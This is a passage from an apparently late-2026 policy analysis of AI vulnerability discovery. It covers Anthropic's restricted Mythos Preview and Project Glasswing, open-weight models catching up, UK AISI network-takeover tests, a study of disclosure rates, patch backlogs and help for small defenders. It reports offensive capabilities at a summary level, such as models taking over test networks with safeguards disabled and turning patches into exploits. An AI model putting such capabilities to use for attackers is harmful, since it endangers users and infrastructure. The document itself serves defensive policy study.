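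"Comparable" applies to only part of what Mythos Preview could do. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The ability to exploit a single piece of software therefore arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast, but the forecast may still prove about right for taking over a whole network.

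### Did attackers have the capability all along?

Some security researchers think defenders never had much of a head start. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models the relevant pieces of code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview.

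But AISLE had already done much of the search by picking out the code. A real search starts with thousands of files and no hint about which contains a flaw. Another security company, Semgrep, tested a middle case in *Needles and haystacks*, where the model gets the whole file but not the faulty passage. Five models had eight attempts each at the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and none produced a completely correct answer. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus came closest. It named the right part of the file every time, but only once as its main finding.

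AISLE answered with a program that has a model examine an entire codebase piece by piece. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a rerun cast doubt on that conclusion.

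The new bugs are AISLE's best evidence, since nobody knew in advance where they were. They suggest that patient attackers could already find some serious flaws with free models in April. Finding a known flaw again is weaker evidence, and a model that flagged every file would also do it, so false alarms matter as much as hits. Neither result shows that small models could turn these flaws into working exploits, and the ability to do that was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

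### What attackers don't yet have

The most capable models improved a lot while open-weight models were catching up with April's frontier. After its spring tests of Mythos Preview, AISI spent five months building a new test network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than earlier test networks and, unlike them, contained no weak path for the model to discover.

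AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

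These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so a member of the public with an ordinary account couldn't expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones.

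Even so, AI now has a capability worth keeping from attackers that it didn't have in April. GPT-6 Astra dates from early September, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between January and early April 2027. The lag could be longer for tasks involving whole networks, where open-weight models have done worst.

### States and criminals

These dates describe when a capability becomes available to everyone. A state with its own AI developers, or with spies who can steal model files, may have it sooner. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers were using autonomous attack tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, before Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government, and its account doesn't establish which model the hackers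 used. Still, a defender mainly worried about a hostile state shouldn't count on any head start.

Most criminals are in no hurry to use the best model. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw clear evidence in September that attackers were using AI to write deceptive emails, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack. He saw little evidence that they were commonly using it to create zero-days, and no rise in the use of zero-days overall. He guessed that flaws several years old still earn criminals enough money. He expects them to switch quickly once AI can do the whole job.

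The price of attacking with AI is already falling. A full attempt at AISI's 32-step network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also got the least far. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. A criminal gang could afford that, and would not need to find an unknown flaw. Models that run on a home computer take longer to catch up. They lag behind the most capable models by up to a year, according to 2025 figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

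October also brought a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that some in the industry called "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, to reconsider his position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as when the risks began to materialise. But defenders often find disclosed flaws before attackers do, and a rise in disclosures doesn't show which models attackers use.

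### How much time defenders had

The first Glasswing partners had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a patch takes about ten weeks to ship with Mythos Preview and nine more to reach users. A partner that started in April therefore had barely enough time to protect its users from an average flaw. The 150 or so organisations that joined at the start of June had about 12 weeks, which was enough to ship the patch but not for most users to install it.

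Since the end of August, the critics' first premise has held for the kind of exploit that Mythos Preview could build against a single program. It doesn't yet hold for what GPT-6 Astra did to Zero Energy, except perhaps for a few states. Developers can't easily lift the restriction on the older capability while keeping it on the newer one, because a request for an exploit may look the same whether the target is easy or hard. A classifier that blocks both will refuse a technician who asks about something an attacker can already do with a free download. The technician can download GLM-5.3 too, and Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai promoted it by arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed-model companies for access.

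## What happened when a few large organisations got the strongest model first?

Project Glasswing is the best available test of the critics' second premise, that the restricted tool gives defenders a real advantage. From April 2026, a few very large organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while others that make similar products did not. Those with access then disclosed far more vulnerabilities than the rest, including more of the serious ones, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Nobody has yet shown that attacks fell as a result.

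### Counting the flaws

A publicly disclosed vulnerability usually receives an entry in an international register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The entry names the affected product, and sometimes the person who found the flaw. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, searched the register in April and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and one that credited Glasswing. These credits are a poor measure of Glasswing's results, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product has no need to name the tool it used.

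Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, avoided this problem by assigning each vulnerability to the firm whose product it affects, regardless of who found it. The study covers 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. About one in eight affected products of thirteen organisations with early access, namely the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap home routers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could ever get Mythos. A smaller group is 26 large non-Chinese firms outside the thirteen, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these may have been among the roughly 150 unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in June, so Mosk's comparison with them ends in May.

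The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose a partner published 10 flaws a month before April and 30 a month afterwards, while a firm without access went from 10 to 15. The second firm's increase roughly indicates how much the partner's disclosures would have risen without access, as public AI tools improved and more people looked for flaws. The partner's disclosures tripled while the other firm's grew by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling of disclosures (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2).

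This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. As a check, Mosk tested for a difference as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found none between the groups at that date.

Chinese law complicates the comparison. Companies in China must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. The method compares growth, not levels, so steady rules don't distort the result. But a crackdown after April would hold down the Chinese numbers and make the partners look better. Mosk found no sign of a crackdown. Chinese firms published about 62 flaws a month in the six months after the launch, up from 46 in the six months before, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. But public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every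 database.

### What access added

In the six months after the launch, the organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. They had been publishing 29 flaws a month each, and Mosk estimates that access added about 36 a month. The margin of error is wide because there were only thirteen organisations, and the rise could be anywhere from about 40% to about 240%.

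The increase included serious flaws. The number of high-impact flaws, which Mosk defines as those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. The number that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. The partners also found more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. These rose about as much as memory errors, which suit AI best because a crash proves that the flaw is real.

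The partners could have been clearing out old reports that they had never published, but the timing suggests otherwise. A firm reserves a CVE number once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw. The median wait between reserving the number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise. (A firm might reserve the number only when its fix is ready, so a short wait doesn't prove that it found the flaw recently.)

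The rise was uneven. Google's monthly disclosures rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592. Apple's roughly doubled. The Linux Foundation's averaged about nine before the launch and about nine and a half from June. No single organisation accounts for the overall result, because disclosures still about double when Mosk leaves out Google, which raises the average most.

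The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Extra disclosures by organisations with access |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, to September | About 120% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name, to September | About 90% |
| All 267 Chinese firms, with a separate estimate for the public model Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May | About 40% |

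The lower figures matter more to a defender in Europe or North America who was left out, because the Chinese firms lacked every model from Anthropic and OpenAI, not just Mythos. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build working exploits, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the attack goals, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 38%, and GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model of the time, 21%. A small software company in Leeds therefore had a better substitute for Mythos than one in Shenzhen, even though the public versions of the American models refuse some security work.

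Both of the lowest figures probably understate Mythos's effect. The calculation behind the 63% attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but the partners were already using Mythos in March, before the public launch.

The comparison behind the 40% figure ends before the largest increases. Even against the Chinese firms, the gap was only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second. The comparison group also includes at least one organisation that had Mythos. Mosk counts Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, among the 26 firms without access, but Anthropic named it as a Glasswing partner in its progress update of 22 May.

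Cloudflare's record also shows that the CVE register can miss many bugs. By May the company had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, but from June it published about one CVE entry a month, the same rate as before. This is probably because Cloudflare runs much of its software on its own servers. It can fix flaws there without asking anyone to install an update, so it has little reason to publish an entry.

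Anthropic chose its partners, which employ some of the largest security teams in the world, for their importance. The study is good evidence that such organisations find more flaws with a better model, but much weaker evidence about what a firm with three programmers would do with one.

### Where the outside researchers went

Outsiders find most of the flaws in large software firms' products and report them, often for a reward known as a bug bounty. After April these people were competing with internal teams that had a much better tool. An average partner's own staff found about 4 of the flaws it published each month before the launch, and about 32 afterwards.

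Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than they otherwise would have, based on a comparison with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop work altogether, so Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model had not reached, and that part of Glasswing's benefit spread with them.

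The amounts are small, however. Only 981 of the researchers had done more than half of their 2024 work on the partners' code. Their reports fell by about one flaw per researcher every two years on that code and rose by about one every three years elsewhere. That comes to fewer than 30 extra flaws a month from the whole group, spread over thousands of other firms. Part of the shift may also be unrelated to Glasswing, because these researchers' reports on the partners' code had been falling slowly since early 2025.

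Reports to the partners from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Individuals with no stated employer found about 11 of the average partner's published flaws each month before the launch and 33 after it. They didn't have Mythos. Publicity may have attracted some of them, but better public models are also a plausible explanation. If so, defenders without the restricted model also became much more productive in these months, though not as fast as those who had it.

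### Did attacks fall?

Publishing more flaws could have shown attackers where to look before users installed the patches. Mosk therefore checked the partners' flaws against two catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, one kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency and the other by VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Of the flaws the partners together published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch.

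A share can fall this way through dilution. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit two of them, or 2%. Its staff then get a better tool and find another 100 flaws that no attacker knew about. The company now publishes 200 and attackers still exploit two, so the share halves to 1% even though customers suffer as many attacks as before.

The counts are also too small to be conclusive. The number of flaws exploited within three months of publication fell by an estimated third relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but the margin of error runs from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The Chinese firms add little evidence because attackers exploited only eight of their flaws within three months in the period Mosk used, and the first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears about six months after publication. Mosk calls the decline in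 the share "suggestive rather than established".

Finding flaws early would help most with zero-days. The share of the partners' flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms' share. But many zero-days are discovered only because somebody notices an attack, while flaws found by scanning code are usually ones no attacker was using. Finding many more flaws by scanning will therefore lower the zero-day share even if attackers use as many zero-days as before.

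If Glasswing prevented attacks, the number of zero-days should also fall, but so far there has been no measurable drop. The partners have only about four a month between them, so even a large fall would be hard to see in half a year. Before the launch, attackers had also already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Any preventive effect may therefore take longer to appear.

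The evidence is more reassuring about the opposite fear. The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard score that predicts exploitation, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers had more material to work with but didn't visibly use it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of published flaws was far up but the number exploited wasn't growing from year to year. His account is only partly independent support, since Mosk relied on VulnCheck's catalogue.

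### Ten thousand flaws found, and how many fixed?

The partners' own reports are more dramatic than Mosk's estimates. Anthropic reported that after about a month, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

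These figures have no comparison group, and a team with a famous new tool may search harder. The Firefox comparison at least involves one maker and one product, and Mozilla repaired what it found. Mosk reports that Epoch AI observed a spike in serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large technology firms after Glasswing began. The timing is consistent with an effect from Mythos, but it doesn't show how much of the spike came from Mythos.

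*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave a much bleaker account in September. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, of which about 10% had reached its public disclosure ledger and 0.8% had a confirmed fix. These figures seem at first to conflict with Mosk's finding that repairs did not slow down.

Garrity and Mosk start from different sets of flaws. Garrity's 26,153 come from Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. They include everything the models flagged, most of which no person had checked, but leave out what the partners found in their own products. Mosk starts from flaws that are already public, usually with a fix. A flaw that no one has checked yet counts against Anthropic in Garrity's figures but doesn't appear in Mosk's.

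Anthropic keeps a dashboard of the open-source scan. The May figures in the table below come from Anthropic's update that month and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quotes the dashboard page as it stood then. Anthropic (2026) posted the later figures on 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
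| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of all candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched is the fairer measure of maintainers' work, because they can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. The share of all candidate flaws that have been patched comes closer to showing how much of the danger the models found has been removed, which is what the public needs to know. Both shares are low. Between May and November, Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports and maintainers patched about 530 more flaws, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled.

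Some of those findings aren't dangerous. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check candidate flaws, and by November they had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed. But "confirmed" includes real bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainer sees no need to fix. More than three fifths of the reports went to maintainers without this outside check. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones in the ledger.

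Anthropic's records also make the fixes hard to count. The ledger listed 202 fixes in September, while the dashboard listed 421. Using the dashboard's figure would raise Garrity's 0.8% to 1.6%. The true number could be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. However, 18 of the flaws Anthropic had revealed were patched before it reported them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched only if the fix came after the report.

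### Whether the partners have a queue too

Garrity's figures don't cover how the partners handled flaws in their own products. Mosk looked for delays in the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. The records show when it sent each report and when the maker shipped a fix. The partners became no slower at fixing these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also checked groups that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat. They passed on fixes for flaws in the partners' products as quickly as before, typically within a day.

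Both measures leave out flaws the partners haven't yet disclosed, and there are probably many. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month, or roughly 2,800 by the end of September. Even the partners' total rise above their earlier rate, whatever caused it, is only about 6,700, yet they had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 organisations and Mosk studied thirteen. Some fixes, like most of Cloudflare's, may also never be entered in the register. Still, Mosk accepts that the partners may not have enough people to repair the flaws they haven't yet disclosed.

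So Garrity and Mosk can both be right. Flaws that become public are fixed as promptly as before, but a long queue has built up before disclosure. The queue is longest where the person who has to write the patch didn't ask for the report. By late May, some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Serious flaws were taking them an average of two weeks to patch.

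Companies that scan their own code patch more flaws. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's open-source scan, most of which were found by the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code. A weaker model may therefore help remove more flaws than a stronger one if its users can fix the software immediately rather than wait for someone else to do it. This supports the critics' case for wider access where defenders have programmers and control the code.

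In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and repairing them, and that many of its partners were already using Mythos to write patches. By October it still had too few people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service offers free, regular scans to projects that sign up.

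On the same day, Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a wider programme to support defenders. The company wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Even the 629 patched flaws may still be on people's devices. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer has released a fix, and notes that the fix may not be widely installed. Mosk has no data on installation either. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, open-source software that billions of devices use to secure their connections. A device still running the old version would accept a forged certificate for a website, so an attacker could show its user a convincing copy of a bank's site.

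## Who is left out, and does the protection reach them?

The critics' two remaining premises are that the people left out could have used the restricted tool, and that they don't share in the protection it gives other defenders. Neither holds for everyone. Most individuals get much of the protection through software updates and could do little with the tool themselves. Small public bodies and volunteer programmers need more people more than they need better software. The premises hold best for small companies that write their own software, security firms that look after other people's systems, and capable organisations outside the United States.

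### Phones, browsers and old routers

Someone with a recent phone benefits from Project Glasswing without having heard of it. Anthropic reported flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Google, Apple and Microsoft, all launch partners, send updates straight to their users' devices. Customers of a cloud service have no update to install, because the company repairs its own servers. These people lose almost nothing by not having Mythos, because an iPhone owner who used it to find a flaw would still have to report the flaw to Apple and wait for the same update as everyone else.

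The protection doesn't reach devices that nobody updates. Two of the flaws Anthropic has published are in dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use to connect devices and look up web addresses. After the program's maintainer fixes such a flaw, the router's manufacturer still has to include the fix in a new version of the router's software. The owner may then have to install that version by hand, through a settings page that most people never open. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the router, the flaw remains for as long as the router is in use.

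Attackers often target this kind of equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant, which reported that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. These devices are mostly office products, but like home routers they connect directly to the internet.

The owner of an unsupported camera gains nothing from either policy. Attackers learn about a flaw when it is published, but the camera never gets the fix, so this owner may be slightly worse off when more people search for flaws. Longer support from the manufacturer would help, as would a new camera.

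### Water utilities, schools and clinics

The best figures on small defenders come from American water systems. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary on the news site CyberScoop, counts about 450 large systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. About 80% of US water systems lack basic security practices. Many of the small ones fall below the "cyber poverty line", meaning they don't have the money, staff or expertise to defend themselves. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural systems usually have no security expert.

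In the summer of 2026, Iranian hackers attacked water systems in 12 states. US officials warned in August that attackers were using an AI-written script against a control device that played a key role in these attacks (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The disruption was otherwise limited.

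A better model for finding software flaws would probably not have prevented this. The hackers exploited poor basic security, and the government later advised taking control equipment off the internet where possible and using strong passwords. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on export controls and national cyber defence, finds the same pattern in earlier campaigns that relied on AI. The attackers got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

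AI did make the attackers' preparation easier. A saboteur targeting a pump might once have had to buy the controller or study its manual. Experts told Sabin that AI now cuts the time and expertise this takes. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that badly defended organisations used to get by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If so, a village water system is becoming less safe whether or not anyone restricts Mythos.

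With access to the model, the utility could have checked how its equipment was set up, which doesn't require source code. Fixing flaws in the equipment itself would have been harder. The utility buys its control equipment from a manufacturer and seldom has the source code, so it would have to report any flaw it found, wait for a patch, and then install it on machinery that it can't simply switch off. After the summer attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), teams used this support to review code and settings and to test fixes while the water kept running. The company didn't say how many utilities took part.

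Help of this kind usually has to come from someone better equipped, and the restriction did affect some of those helpers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose job includes helping banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the launch, although some other government agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). State governments also help local ones, and some can make good use of a strong model. Anthropic told StateScoop that one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours (*Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*).

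Jones (2026), in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*, reported that technology officials in most states also need more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and healthcare. The federal government has cancelled funding for state and local cybersecurity, including for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends warnings to thousands of public organisations, such as schools and public hospitals, and helps them respond to attacks.

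A school with one technician, much like the water utility, depends on suppliers for its software and on other people for expert help. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that made heavy use of AI in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations probably already had better security and more staff, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI would save a school. Defenders like the school and the utility are limited far more by capacity than by access to the most capable AI.

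### Small companies that write software

The firm that wrote the clinic's booking system has a programmer and owns the code. If a model finds a flaw, the firm can start writing a patch the same day. Fixes to shared components such as Linux will reach its product eventually, but nobody at Google or Microsoft will check the booking system itself. The critics' premises fit this kind of firm best.

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. At the time, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it.

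The firm did have substitutes. It could scan its code with Claude Opus, which business customers were already using to fix large numbers of flaws, and from the end of August it could download GLM-5.3. In August Anthropic also began letting companies on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5.

Since October, a small company on an ordinary paid plan has been able to apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's verification scheme. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The applicant must require a second proof of identity at login and replace the keys that connect its software to the model at least every seven days. The firm was therefore without Mythos for about six months. How much less secure that left it depends on how many flaws Mythos would have found that Opus missed, and nobody has measured this for a company of its size. Lack of access was the bigger obstacle until October,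 but whether the firm can use Mythos now depends mostly on whether it applies and sets aside the programmer's time.

### Volunteers with more reports than time

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it invited open-source maintainers to apply for access through a separate scheme. But many maintainers have little time to work on what the models find.

Between late May and early November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, and maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week. At that rate they would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. The rate may improve, since many reports are recent and patches take a long time to write. But the number of projects with reports also rose, from 281 in May, when Coopersmith quoted the dashboard, to 680 in November. Maintainers had not yet replied to about 1,450 of the reports.

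This is only part of the backlog. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest. Anthropic attributes the delay to its own limited capacity, and says it also considers how many reports a project already has before contacting the maintainer.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes two experiences that led the foundation to set up its own scanning effort. The security initiative Alpha-Omega ran Mythos-based scans on two Apache projects, and the results were specific and well reasoned. The foundation was also receiving a growing number of AI-generated reports from less considerate people, who run a model on some code and forward whatever it produces.

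Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would probably have improved the average report but also increased the number of reports. A maintainer might prefer good reports to bad ones, but may not be able to handle a hundred, even if they are all good.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free scanning service launched in October, tries to give more help with each flaw. Every report includes an explanation, evidence that the flaw is real and options for fixing it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that some large projects had asked for everything the model found in their code, including findings that nobody had reviewed. Anthropic skips the outside check, so the reports arrive sooner but may contain errors. Projects have to check the reports themselves, a trade-off that may suit a foundation with paid staff better than a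 lone volunteer.

Anthropic made its other offer to open source in August, the Defender Advantage Fund, which has $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. The fund covers patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. The company planned to begin with a few large pilot grants.

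Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but someone still has to decide whether the patch is safe. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. A maintainer whose code runs in millions of products has good reason to take time over that decision. The limit is maintainers' capacity to review patches, and because everyone's software contains open-source components, it also limits how much protection reaches the other groups.

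### How to waste a head start

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that giving a model to chosen defenders does little for hospitals, ports and utilities without triage, translation and distribution as well.

Triage, or choosing whom to help first, can start with companies that run security for thousands of customers, because they can pass on an improvement to all of them. It can also start with the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water, power, transport and communications. Recovery time matters too, since a well-protected power grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

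Translation means turning a model into something a hospital can use. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that national laboratories provide "digital twins", software copies of the systems that run physical equipment, so that a mistake damages the copy instead of the real equipment. Operators would then try the tools and report what doesn't work, and people would keep control of critical decisions until the tools had proved reliable. In medicine, the US health research agency ARPA-H is already putting more than $40 million into automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building digital twins of whole hospitals.

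Distribution means getting the tool installed and working. To do this, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside the operators, because a utility that can't hire a security expert can't hire an AI expert either.

They doubt that companies will do all this unprompted. Small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented market with odd requirements and little money, and training new specialists takes years even if someone pays for it.

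A supporter of open release can reply that security firms and volunteers would build the tools if only they had the model. In July a group that included Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation made a related case for open-weight models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. It argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. (Three of those four were themselves Glasswing launch partners.)

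This reply has some merit. Many of Anthropic's partners had already built security products on Claude Opus, which suggests they would have done the same with Mythos. Anthropic didn't announce until late August, more than four months after Glasswing began, that it was working with partners to put Mythos into their products. It still limits what these partners can sell. A firm can apply to have its own staff use the model on a client's behalf, or to offer a product whose users can't instruct the model. As of October, firms couldn't get approval for a product that lets customers write their own requests.

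Volunteers have also been quick. The hacker collective DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association set up the Water Watch Center in August, and by late November it was providing free monitoring and advice to utilities in 26 states. But it pays security firms to do this work, and it depends on donations. Its founder thinks the federal government will have to step in eventually, according to Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*. The service looks for intruders on a utility's network, which security firms could do long before Mythos, but nobody was paying them to do it for these utilities.

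So the reply is right about customers who can pay, and Ee and Kraprayoon are right about those who can't. Both positions imply that firms that protect many small organisations should have had the model early. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from April, but the smaller firms that a clinic or district council might hire generally didn't.

### What the support programmes offer

Both developers now say much the same as Ee and Kraprayoon. OpenAI wrote in September that access to a capable model is useful only with training and support. The help available grew quickly in the second half of the year.

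| Programme | Who can get help | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme for state and local government | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | $15 million in credits in total, up to $100,000 for a smaller government; weekly training |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | Organisations that secure open-source software | $35 million in credits |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Essential services, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support |
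| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that sign up | Free regular scans with suggested fixes |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | A small first group of infrastructure operators | Models, Anthropic engineers and help from security firms |
| Water Watch Center | Rural US water utilities | Free monitoring and advice |

OpenAI's $1 billion programme is by far the largest. Split equally among the roughly 50,000 water systems in the CyberScoop count, it would come to about $20,000 each, but it also covers other sectors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the money consists of credits, access and training, not cash. A utility can't use it to hire a technician or replace a controller from the 1990s. OpenAI also gains if the programme turns small organisations into customers.

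The company is starting with the United States and wants recipients to use up the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. That timing makes sense, because an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra at around that time if such models keep to their usual lag. But a council with one overworked technician may not be able to apply, learn the tools and fix what they find by March. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

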